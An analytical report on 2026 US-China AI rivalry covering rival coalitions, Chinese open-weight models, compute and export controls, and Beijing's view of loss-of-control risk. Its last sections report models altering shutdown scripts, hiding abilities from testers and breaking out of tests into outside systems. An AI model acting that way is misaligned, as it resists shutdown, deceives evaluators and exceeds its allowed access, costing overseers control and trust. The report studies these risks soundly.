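India was left out of Pax Silica at first but was in its inner group less than a year later. Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India joined during its own AI summit in New Delhi. India was also one of the ten that signed in San Francisco. It gains a say in the new working groups, and the American cargo system is due to reach it in a second phase. India has stayed out of WAICO.

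India still deals with Beijing on AI, however. At the end of the New Delhi summit, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. The declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and Dawn reported criticism that it was too generic to protect the public. India seems to be refusing Chinese leadership while keeping its role as host to both powers.

The UAE has come closest to choosing a side. In February its leading AI company, G42, announced an assurance framework designed to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Washington later relaxed its limits on AI chips for the UAE after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Bean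 lists the UAE's investment company Mubadala among the proposed investors in the Pax Silica fund. The UAE has not joined WAICO, plausibly because it wants large numbers of chips for its data centres and China has few to spare.

Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and has not joined Pax Silica, either by choice or because it was not invited. China offers it training and a voice in a new organisation. But Bean notes that the second phase of the cargo project also covers Indonesia, so Washington has been planning to work with a WAICO member in the same months that it drafted a letter against divided loyalties. The draft letter would have applied to Indonesia only if Indonesia had signed the joint statement.

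Southeast Asia is also divided. Singapore, the region's wealthiest state, and the Philippines, an American treaty ally, belong to Pax Silica. Seven states belong to WAICO, which required nothing of them, and Thailand and Timor-Leste belong to neither.

### Two camps, or a large middle

The case for two camps rests on the membership lists and on what the leaders say. Only one of 58 states is on both lists. Washington has drafted an ultimatum. The Elcano Royal Institute sees Pax Silica as an attempt to set a political and material perimeter, and Chinese state media describe it similarly. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) calls it an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain. Chips also push countries toward two camps, since a government that wants the best American hardware must satisfy Washington that the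 hardware will not leak to China.

The lists are weaker evidence of a new division over AI than they appear to be. If the United States and China had chosen their partners at random from the UN's other members, about four states would have ended up in both groups, so an overlap of one is low but not astonishing. Geography and old alliances could explain the low overlap. Around 135 of the UN's 193 members were on neither list.

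The conduct of several states also supports the view that most will deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined both groups within a month, India still takes part in organisations that China helps to lead, and Indonesia may use an American cargo system while sitting on WAICO's Council. All three fit Basu's observation that developing countries take what they want from each power. The UAE fits it less well, and its plans depend more on advanced chips than those of the other three. States may therefore divide over frontier hardware but continue to mix suppliers for nearly everything else. That seems the most likely outcome at present, though it would be worth reconsidering if Washington expelled Kazakhstan.

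If the world split into two camps, a WAICO member cut off from American technology would depend on China for advanced AI. Beijing could then attach conditions to its help, including rules on dangerous systems. American pressure would have brought about the exclusive membership that Beijing was unwilling to demand. But some members would leave rather than lose access to the United States, so China might end up with more influence over a smaller and poorer group.

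If most states deal with both powers, China will struggle to hold them to a burdensome rule. Suppose it asked Indonesia not to host very large training runs, and the United States had no such rule. Indonesia could still host them using American chips. But if both powers adopted the rule and refused to supply any site that broke it, Indonesia would have nowhere else to buy comparable hardware. Dealing with both sides therefore damages China's prospects as a rival leader more than it damages a two-party framework, as long as the two powers and their partners control the supply of advanced chips. Even then, countries could get around the rule with chips they already own or smuggle in.

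## The models and chips China could offer its partners

China has good models to offer its partners and very few chips, although chips would give it more power to reward or punish them.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, just before the Shanghai conference opened in July 2026. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats the model and the new organisation as parts of one effort, because Beijing's attempt to lead on AI rules would have little influence without models people abroad want to use. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Its evidence included a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in which K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

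Five days later the British and American governments' AI testing institutes reported a much weaker result for K3. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and asks it to build a working attack, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. NIST warns that its estimate for K3 is less certain than those for other models because it is based only on the 41 tasks in this test. The 44-point gap is too large to be due to chance, even with 41 tasks, but the test measures only hacking ability.

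On 23 October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes as a further-trained version of K3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported the same day that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The large discount that Chatham House saw in K3 had therefore partly disappeared by October, at least for customers of Moonshot's own service.

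### How far behind the models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

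K3 was 95 days behind closed models at its release. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released. The figure of about three months is therefore specific to 3 December, since the gap grows by a day each day and shrinks when a better open model is released. The leading closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

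Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A government that wants to run a strong model on its own machines can therefore get a better one from China than from the United States.

In cybersecurity the gap looked larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model with closed models whose release dates are known, using a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that covers only cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162). In October this put it six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

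Epoch made the comparison before K3.1 Pro's weights were public, and K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). K3 scored 33 per cent on the same test. The three-month and six-month figures differ partly because they concern different Chinese models, so they are not good evidence that China is especially weak in cybersecurity.

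Most other estimates of the gap are longer than three months. Epoch AI put the average gap on its general index at four months in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that two Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. NIST put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind across five fields. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang gives American laboratories a lead of six to nine months.

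The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. NIST's estimate for DeepSeek V4 also drew partly on unseen tests. A partner's own work resembles an unseen test more than a public one, so three months probably understates the gap a partner would experience. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

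### Adoption abroad and the hold it gives

Alibaba's Qwen models had nearly one billion cumulative downloads by August, according to Chatham House, citing the *South China Morning Post*. Downloads are a weak measure of adoption abroad, because one developer may download a model many times and a single download can serve a whole company. The total is also not broken down by country, so it does not show whether WAICO's members use Qwen more than other states do.

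Demand for Chinese open models is likely to grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain market share in repetitive automated tasks, and argues that their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability. Much of what a ministry wants from AI, such as sorting forms or translating letters, is repetitive, and a model several months behind the best may do it well enough. American policy has also helped. In June, Washington made Anthropic cut foreigners off from its newest models. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, later predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* that much of the world would lean toward Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin.

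But popularity of this kind gives China little control over the users. A company that sells a hosted service runs the model on computers it controls, so it can raise the price, watch for misuse or close an account, which is why Washington's June order worked. A chip supplier usually can't switch off what it has already delivered, but it can refuse customers the software updates, spare parts and eventual replacements they need. Someone who has downloaded K3.1 Pro can run it for as long as the hardware lasts, even if Moonshot or Beijing objects. The developer also can't enforce safety limits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation.

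In *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, Vaknin (2026) thinks that wide use could still create dependence. As people build applications on Chinese models and train staff to use them, switching becomes harder, and China gains influence without having the best model. That is plausible for a hospital system that a contractor has adapted over several years, but switching may be easy for simpler uses. Willison ran K3.1 Pro with a tool that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface, and a developer using such a tool can change models without rebuilding much.

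Beijing could also withhold new versions of Chinese models. Chatham House, citing the *Financial Times*, says that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models at all. An old model loses value quickly when better ones appear every few months, so the threat would be real. Withholding a model from particular countries would be hard, though, because a file that China gives to Indonesia can be passed on to anyone. A general ban would work better, but it would sacrifice the openness that makes the models attractive.

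China would gain more control over its partners by supplying the machines that run the models than by offering the models for download. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 19 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model takes more. A poor country may have no such machines and would have to rent them. China would regain the control it gave up with the download if a Chinese company rented them out, but would gain almost nothing if an American cloud company did.

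Emily Weinstein, who works at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Axios something similar. She warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which China supplies models together with cheap or free infrastructure that does not work with American systems. The phrase refers to the telecoms networks that Huawei sold across the developing world. China would need enough AI chips to build this infrastructure.

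### Huawei's output and what China could spare

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million from Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026). The difference in quality is larger. Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

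Even if all 1.5 million chips were Ascend 950s, they would equal only about 750,000 H100s. OpenAI alone was using more than twice that at the end of 2025. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

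Epoch's figures cover Huawei's production but not its exports. China's own demand, however, is a good guide to how many chips it could spare. Chinese companies are renting the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in foreign data centres this year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the *South China Morning Post*. That is more than Huawei's whole annual output by the calculation above. Other Chinese firms make AI chips too, but since Chinese companies rent this much computing power abroad, China has no surplus.

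A small export could still give China considerable influence. If Beijing set aside 5 per cent of Huawei's output, or 37,500 H100 equivalents, and divided it equally among WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 1,000. That would run several dozen copies of K3.1 Pro, which is enough for the ministries and universities of a small country but not for a state with the UAE's ambitions. China could therefore probably supply a coalition of countries that want to use AI, but it could not beat Washington's offer to countries that want to host very large data centres.

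### What the American controls cover

Washington controls three things that affect this supply: the equipment for making chips, the chips themselves, and remote use of chips in other countries.

The equipment controls do the most to limit Huawei. It relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot fit as many transistors on a chip as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Somala and Bye think China is unlikely to have its own before 2030. Huawei is making up for SMIC's limits with larger chips, designs better suited to AI, and systems that join 8,192 chips. But larger chips have more defects, and in a system that large, chips far apart communicate more slowly than chips close together.

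Nvidia's H200 is the most powerful finished chip that American rules let China import. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same computing speed. It is twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 and less than a third as fast as Nvidia's B300, which China still could not buy. American rules also apply to re-exports, so China cannot simply pass licensed H200s to its partners. But each H200 that a Chinese laboratory receives could free about two Huawei chips for export.

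The newest American control covers remote access to chips. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. According to a November note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, American rules have since 19 November required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data-centre owners in third countries such as Malaysia, a WAICO member, may now have to choose between Chinese customers and American chips. Losing the rented chips would also make Chinese laboratories depend more on Huawei, which would leave fewer Huawei chips for China's partners.

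*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes a simultaneous effort against smuggled chips and distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Vaknin reports allegations that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denies. Sceptics point out that Moonshot's K3 and the Anthropic model launched only about two weeks apart.

### Whether the controls cap China or push it forward

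Ryan Hass argues that export controls have sped up China's drive for self-reliance, and Huawei's recent history gives his argument some support. The first Trump administration tried to cripple the company, but it is now central to China's AI effort. In September it presented an accelerated chip roadmap that aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. The controls guarantee Huawei customers, because Chinese laboratories that cannot buy from Nvidia must buy domestic chips.

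However, demand alone will not enable China to make lithography machines. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia through 2030, both in the quality of its chips and in total output, because Nvidia is improving too. For a partner of China that needs large amounts of computing power this decade, the limits on Chinese chips will matter much more than China's progress toward self-reliance. That could reverse in the 2030s if China learns to make the machines, and the controls would then have helped to create a supplier that Washington could not restrain.

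The controls have done less to hold back Chinese models. With about a tenth of the world's compute, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier, partly by using rented and smuggled American chips. The November measures will test how much they depended on those chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing power. If these forecasts are right, the controls will weaken China's free models as well as its supply of chips.

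### What the gap means for a treaty

A small gap between American and Chinese models gives Washington a reason to want China included in any slowdown. If American laboratories stopped on their own and Moonshot kept its pace, a Chinese model could match the best public American one in roughly three months. With a nine-month lead, the United States could pause for six months and still be ahead, so it would need China's agreement less.

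*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that computing power matters more than a few months of research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research itself, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. The United States therefore seems able to slow down and let China's models draw closer without losing its real advantage, which is compute.

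Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. The objection has some force, because at the end of 2025 all of China had only a little more compute than OpenAI. A single Chinese programme would therefore have had about as much as the largest American laboratory, instead of a ninth as much. But Beijing would have to take chips from every other Chinese user to build it.

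China's incentives are mixed too. An equal limit on the size of training runs would constrain American laboratories first, since they have more chips, so it should appeal to Beijing more the further China falls behind. But if China fell behind, it would also have less to offer in return, and an agreement that left the chip controls in place would preserve its disadvantage. The November measures may therefore leave China more interested in a treaty and the United States less willing to make concessions for one.

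Neither government can be sure how large the gap is, because laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. A treaty on loss of control would apply to private models first. American officials could believe they are a year ahead while Chinese officials believe they have nearly caught up, and each side would then expect better terms than the other would offer.

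Open weights would be an especially difficult issue to settle in a treaty. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If Chinese companies keep publishing models three to eight months behind the frontier, a dangerous ability that appears in an American laboratory will soon be available to everyone, including states outside the treaty, and a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. Washington would therefore have good reason to ask China to stop publishing weights above some level of ability, but China would have to give up the one good it can offer its partners in abundance. Removing dangerous material from training, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, would be a smaller sacrifice for China, but it lowered that model's hacking score by less than ten points.

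## What China's conduct shows about its foreign policy priorities

A coalition or a treaty would require China to give something up, whether scarce chips, free models or some freedom to develop AI as it likes. Official statements are weak evidence of whether it would do so, because a government can call for human control of AI without giving anything up. Demands are better evidence, because a government that presses hard for one thing has less bargaining power left for others. The best evidence is what a government spends, risks or goes without, and China has so far done very little of this for AI safety.

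### What Beijing says it wants

When Xi received Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026, he called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also praised progress on trade and proposed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability" for the next three years and beyond, which would cover the rest of Trump's term. The account does not mention AI.

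Foreign Minister Wang Yi answered seven questions about the summit the next day, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He devoted one answer to Taiwan, one to trade and one to exchanges between ordinary people, including an invitation to 50,000 young Americans. He too left out AI. Yet a week later *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing research group Concordia AI, reported that the two countries were launching an AI dialogue. The omission therefore shows only that officials did not count AI among the results most worth announcing, not that they ignored it.

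By the autumn, AI had risen among China's priorities. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). A few days later, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, used stronger words, saying the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" in an interview quoted in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

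In Xinhua's account of that meeting, Xi warned of "major setbacks" in relations if Washington mishandled Taiwan, but attached no consequence to a failure on AI. This wording is a better guide to China's priorities than the order of topics, which puts AI after trade and after cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud, but puts Taiwan last. Taiwan is plainly still the first priority, followed by stable relations and trade, and AI safety is a recent addition well below them.

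### What Beijing asks for

China's most concrete demand on AI is for fewer American restrictions. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing used the May summit to extend the trade truce, gain time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. In his briefing, Wang asked each side to respect the other's "right to development", a phrase broad enough to include chips.

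China has also written this complaint into its safety policy. TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards and works under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In September it issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a new edition of its main guidance on AI risks. The framework lists the export controls of "certain countries" as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips, software and services. Chinese negotiators can therefore present chip controls as part of any discussion of AI safety, and American negotiators who consider them a separate matter will have trouble keeping them out. The link has some practical basis. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) includes safety evaluation, along with training and everyday use, in the work for which Chinese developers lack the best chips.

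Beijing has taken risks to loosen American export controls. In October 2025 it announced sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals that magnets and much military equipment depend on. It suspended the restrictions for a year when Washington suspended a rule extending its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Rare earths are probably China's strongest economic weapon, but each time Beijing uses them, customers have another reason to find other suppliers.

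China doesn't always want American chips. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told Chinese companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing seems willing to go without some computing power now so that domestic manufacturers have customers. If so, an American offer of more finished chips would be worth less to China in a treaty negotiation than it appears. Chip-making equipment would be worth more, but it is what Washington is least willing to sell. China also weakened its complaint about export controls when it introduced AI export controls of its own in October 2026, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models.

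These public accounts do not mention Xi asking Washington to restrain American laboratories, although most frontier AI is American. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had warned in September that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. A government that feared a runaway American model above all would probably ask for limits on such models. According to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Trump said before the September talks that China, like him, wanted to leave AI where it was. That is Trump's account of China's position, but it fits what Beijing has and has not requested. One likely reason Beijing has not asked for limits on American laboratories is that they would have to apply to Chinese ones as well.

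### Partners without allies

Chinese diplomats say their policy is to form partnerships, not alliances. Beijing has partnerships of various grades with more than a hundred countries and organisations. The partners typically promise trade, consultation and respect for each other's main concerns, but do not commit to fight for each other. The policy took shape in the early 1980s, after China let its alliance with the Soviet Union expire. It keeps China out of other countries' wars and lets it deal with both sides of a quarrel. For instance, China has partnerships with both Iran and Saudi Arabia, and in 2023 it hosted the talks where the two agreed to restore diplomatic relations.

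North Korea is the exception. In a 1961 treaty that is still in force, China and North Korea each promise to give the other immediate military help "by all means at its disposal" if another state attacks. The treaty also bars either country from joining a bloc directed against the other. It contains both the obligations and the exclusivity that WAICO lacks.

China had special reasons to sign a mutual defence treaty with North Korea. North Korea borders China and lies between it and the American troops in South Korea, and China had already fought a war there from 1950 to 1953. Even this alliance has limits, as China voted for UN sanctions after North Korea's nuclear tests. China has signed no other mutual defence treaty since, while the United States has defence commitments to dozens of countries.

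An AI coalition needs no defence treaty, but its members may need protection from US penalties. If Washington carried out the threat in its draft letter and cut off a country for belonging to both groups, that country would look to Beijing to replace the lost chips or retaliate on its behalf, but a Chinese partnership doesn't oblige Beijing to do either.

### What China did for Iran

The US-Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, severely tested this policy. Few countries had more formal ties to China than Iran, which had signed a 25-year cooperation agreement with it in 2021 and belonged to both the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. China was also the largest buyer of Iranian oil (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

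China did not enter the war, and its public help was diplomatic. The foreign ministry said the conflict "should not have happened in the first place", according to Outlook India's *At Trump-Xi Summit, China Draws Red Line, Warns Of 'Conflicts' Over Taiwan* (2026). Wang said China had worked to promote peace talks, and he called for a permanent ceasefire. Xi gave Trump a state welcome in Beijing, with a 21-gun salute, while the war was still unsettled.

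Xi also gave Washington some of what it wanted on Iran. The White House said the two countries agreed that the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, "must remain open" and that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by To Vima (2026). The White House also said Xi opposed tolls on ships in the strait and showed interest in buying more American oil, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Trump told Fox News that Xi would like to help reopen the strait, CBS News reported.

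These are the American versions, and Wang's was more careful. He wanted the strait reopened "on the basis of continued ceasefire" and left the nuclear issue to negotiation between Washington and Tehran. *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a Heritage Foundation paper, described the Chinese position as informal alignment with the United States on some points. Heritage is conservative and has little reason to flatter Beijing.

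China's oil purchases probably help Iran more than any statement of support, because they bring in money that American sanctions are meant to block. But China gets oil in return, and it has its own reasons to want tankers moving through Hormuz. Beijing may have given covert help that isn't in the public record. On that record, China did little to help Iran when it was attacked, and protected its own relationship with the attacker.

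Iran still signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July. A country under heavy sanctions has few other places to get advanced AI, so its signature is weak evidence of how Indonesia or Brazil would judge China's reliability. Iran is also a harder test than most that an AI coalition would face, because defending it would have risked war with the United States, whereas supplying computing power to a partner would risk American penalties. China could refuse to defend a partner and still supply it with computing power, though it has yet to supply partners on a large scale.

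### Limited aims or a plan to displace America

Scholars disagree about China's overall aims. In *What Does China Want?* (*International Security*, 2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argue that these aims are clear, long-standing and limited. China cares about its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign economic relations, they write, and its leaders worry more about stability at home than about running the world. They searched some 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches for three expressions: "struggle", "the rise of the East and decline of the West", and the assurance that China has no intention of replacing the United States. Writers who see China as a challenger often quote the first two, but Kang and his colleagues find that neither supports that view when read in context.

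The strongest evidence offered that China does not seek world leadership is that its demands about Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong have changed little as its power has grown. A country seeking world leadership would presumably have asked for more. The 2026 summit accounts fit this view well, since they describe Xi as wanting quiet on Taiwan, steady trade and a predictable US government.

Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion. Doshi, who later worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, compares a large collection of Communist Party texts with what China did. He describes a strategy in three stages. From 1989 China tried to weaken American power over it. After the 2008 financial crisis it began building its own order in Asia, and from about 2016 it extended this effort worldwide. His best evidence is that military, economic and diplomatic policy changed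 at roughly the same times. In the 1990s, for example, China bought submarines, mines and missiles that could keep the American navy away, and put off building aircraft carriers. After 2008 it built carriers, which are more useful for projecting power.

Doshi's case rests partly on institutions, which show that China will sometimes pay to lead. China subscribed about $30 billion of the $100 billion capital of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, and holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block major decisions. WAICO's known costs are tiny by comparison. But the bank is not a bloc either, since Britain and Germany joined it over American objections and it has financed projects with the World Bank.

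The main objection to Kang and his colleagues is that published speeches cannot show whether China is sincere when it denies wanting to replace the United States, since a patient challenger would deny it too. Some of China's "limited" aims are also dangerous. Taking Taiwan by force could start a war between nuclear powers, and Vietnam and the Philippines do not accept China's claims in the South China Sea.

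Doshi's critics can answer that the same conduct also fits more modest aims. A country would buy submarines and missiles to keep the American navy out of a war over Taiwan, whether or not it wanted to lead the world. A sequence of stages is easier to find in hindsight, when the historian knows which documents mattered. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston takes a third view in *China in a World of Orders* (2019), arguing that there is no single American-led order for China to accept or overthrow. In his view, China supports some sets of rules, such as those on sovereignty and much of trade, and resists others, especially those on political rights.

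Johnston's approach suits AI best because it allows for China wanting strict rules on one danger and none on another. The two main theories still lead to different expectations. If Kang and his colleagues are right, Beijing has little reason to take on the burden of an exclusive AI bloc, and WAICO will remain a way to gain goodwill with little effort. China could sign a treaty on loss of control without giving up any larger ambition, but it would resist foreign inspectors as an intrusion on its sovereignty. If Doshi is right, WAICO may be an early stage of something Beijing will commit far more to later. Beijing would then value a treaty mainly as a way to slow the United States, and it might sign readily and cheat when that was to its advantage.

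Verification is therefore a problem under both theories. A China with limited aims might keep its promise but refuse to let anyone check, while an ambitious China would need checking more. The events of 2026 do not show which theory is right. China's restraint over Iran fits limited aims, but it also fits a rival content to let the United States exhaust itself in another war.

### How seriously Beijing takes loss of control

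Chinese regulators have warned about loss of control every year since 2024, and the warnings have become more specific. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 edition of the safety framework did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets the accompanying plan for technical standards as a sign of growing official concern.

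In the 2026 edition, TC260 cites actual incidents in which models altered a shutdown script to keep working, concealed their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test into real outside systems. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and that people may lose the ability to predict or direct the process. It also promises to study common norms for catastrophic risks, but in the same set of principles it calls innovation the first priority.

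None of this binds a company directly. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state television programme *News 1+1* in September that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, though regulators can use it as a benchmark. An AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new duties for developers either, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The same newsletter describes a TC260 guide to classifying and grading AI incidents. The guide could help with an incident channel, because two governments must agree on which incidents are serious before they can warn each other about them.

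In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents. They also said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times calls these rules joint guidelines, so they too probably don't have the force of law.

China has shown that it can regulate AI strictly. Since 2023, companies have had to put public chatbots through a security assessment and register them before launch, which adds delay and expense. Much of the assessment concerns political content, which suggests that officials fear forbidden speech more than loss of control. Officials could fairly reply that testers can tell whether a chatbot has insulted the Party, but nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a model would resist human oversight.

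China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is also a modest commitment. Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it served mainly to represent China in international discussions. Britain's institute, by contrast, tests models itself, as it did with Kimi K3. The Chinese association gives foreign scientists someone to talk to, but it could not yet check whether a Chinese laboratory was obeying a treaty.

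Chinese scientists have gone further than their government on loss of control. Several of the best known, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have joined Western colleagues in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, they warned that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control. Zheng Nanning warned at the World AI Conference that month that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI three months earlier.

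Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering best known for his work on internet censorship, proposed similar rules in November 2026. According to the news site Guangming Online, he would let AI plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but not rewrite its final goals, approve its own upgrades, keep expanding its resources on its own, or widen its own permissions. He thinks a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. Developers often train agents by rewarding results, and an agent that gives its goal more weight than its limits will treat human interference as an obstacle.

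These scientists don't speak for the state, and few of their proposals have become rules. But Zheng reached the leadership directly, and prominent Chinese academics would be unlikely to repeat such warnings at official conferences if the leadership objected. The leadership at least tolerates the argument and may be considering it.

In mid-November 2026, the warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. A later article on the journal's website repeats the main point, that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers doubt that it marks a change of policy, and the journal did not call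 for a slowdown. The website article also treats the danger as one of several challenges, including the AI gap between rich and poor countries.

### Safety and the drive to spread AI

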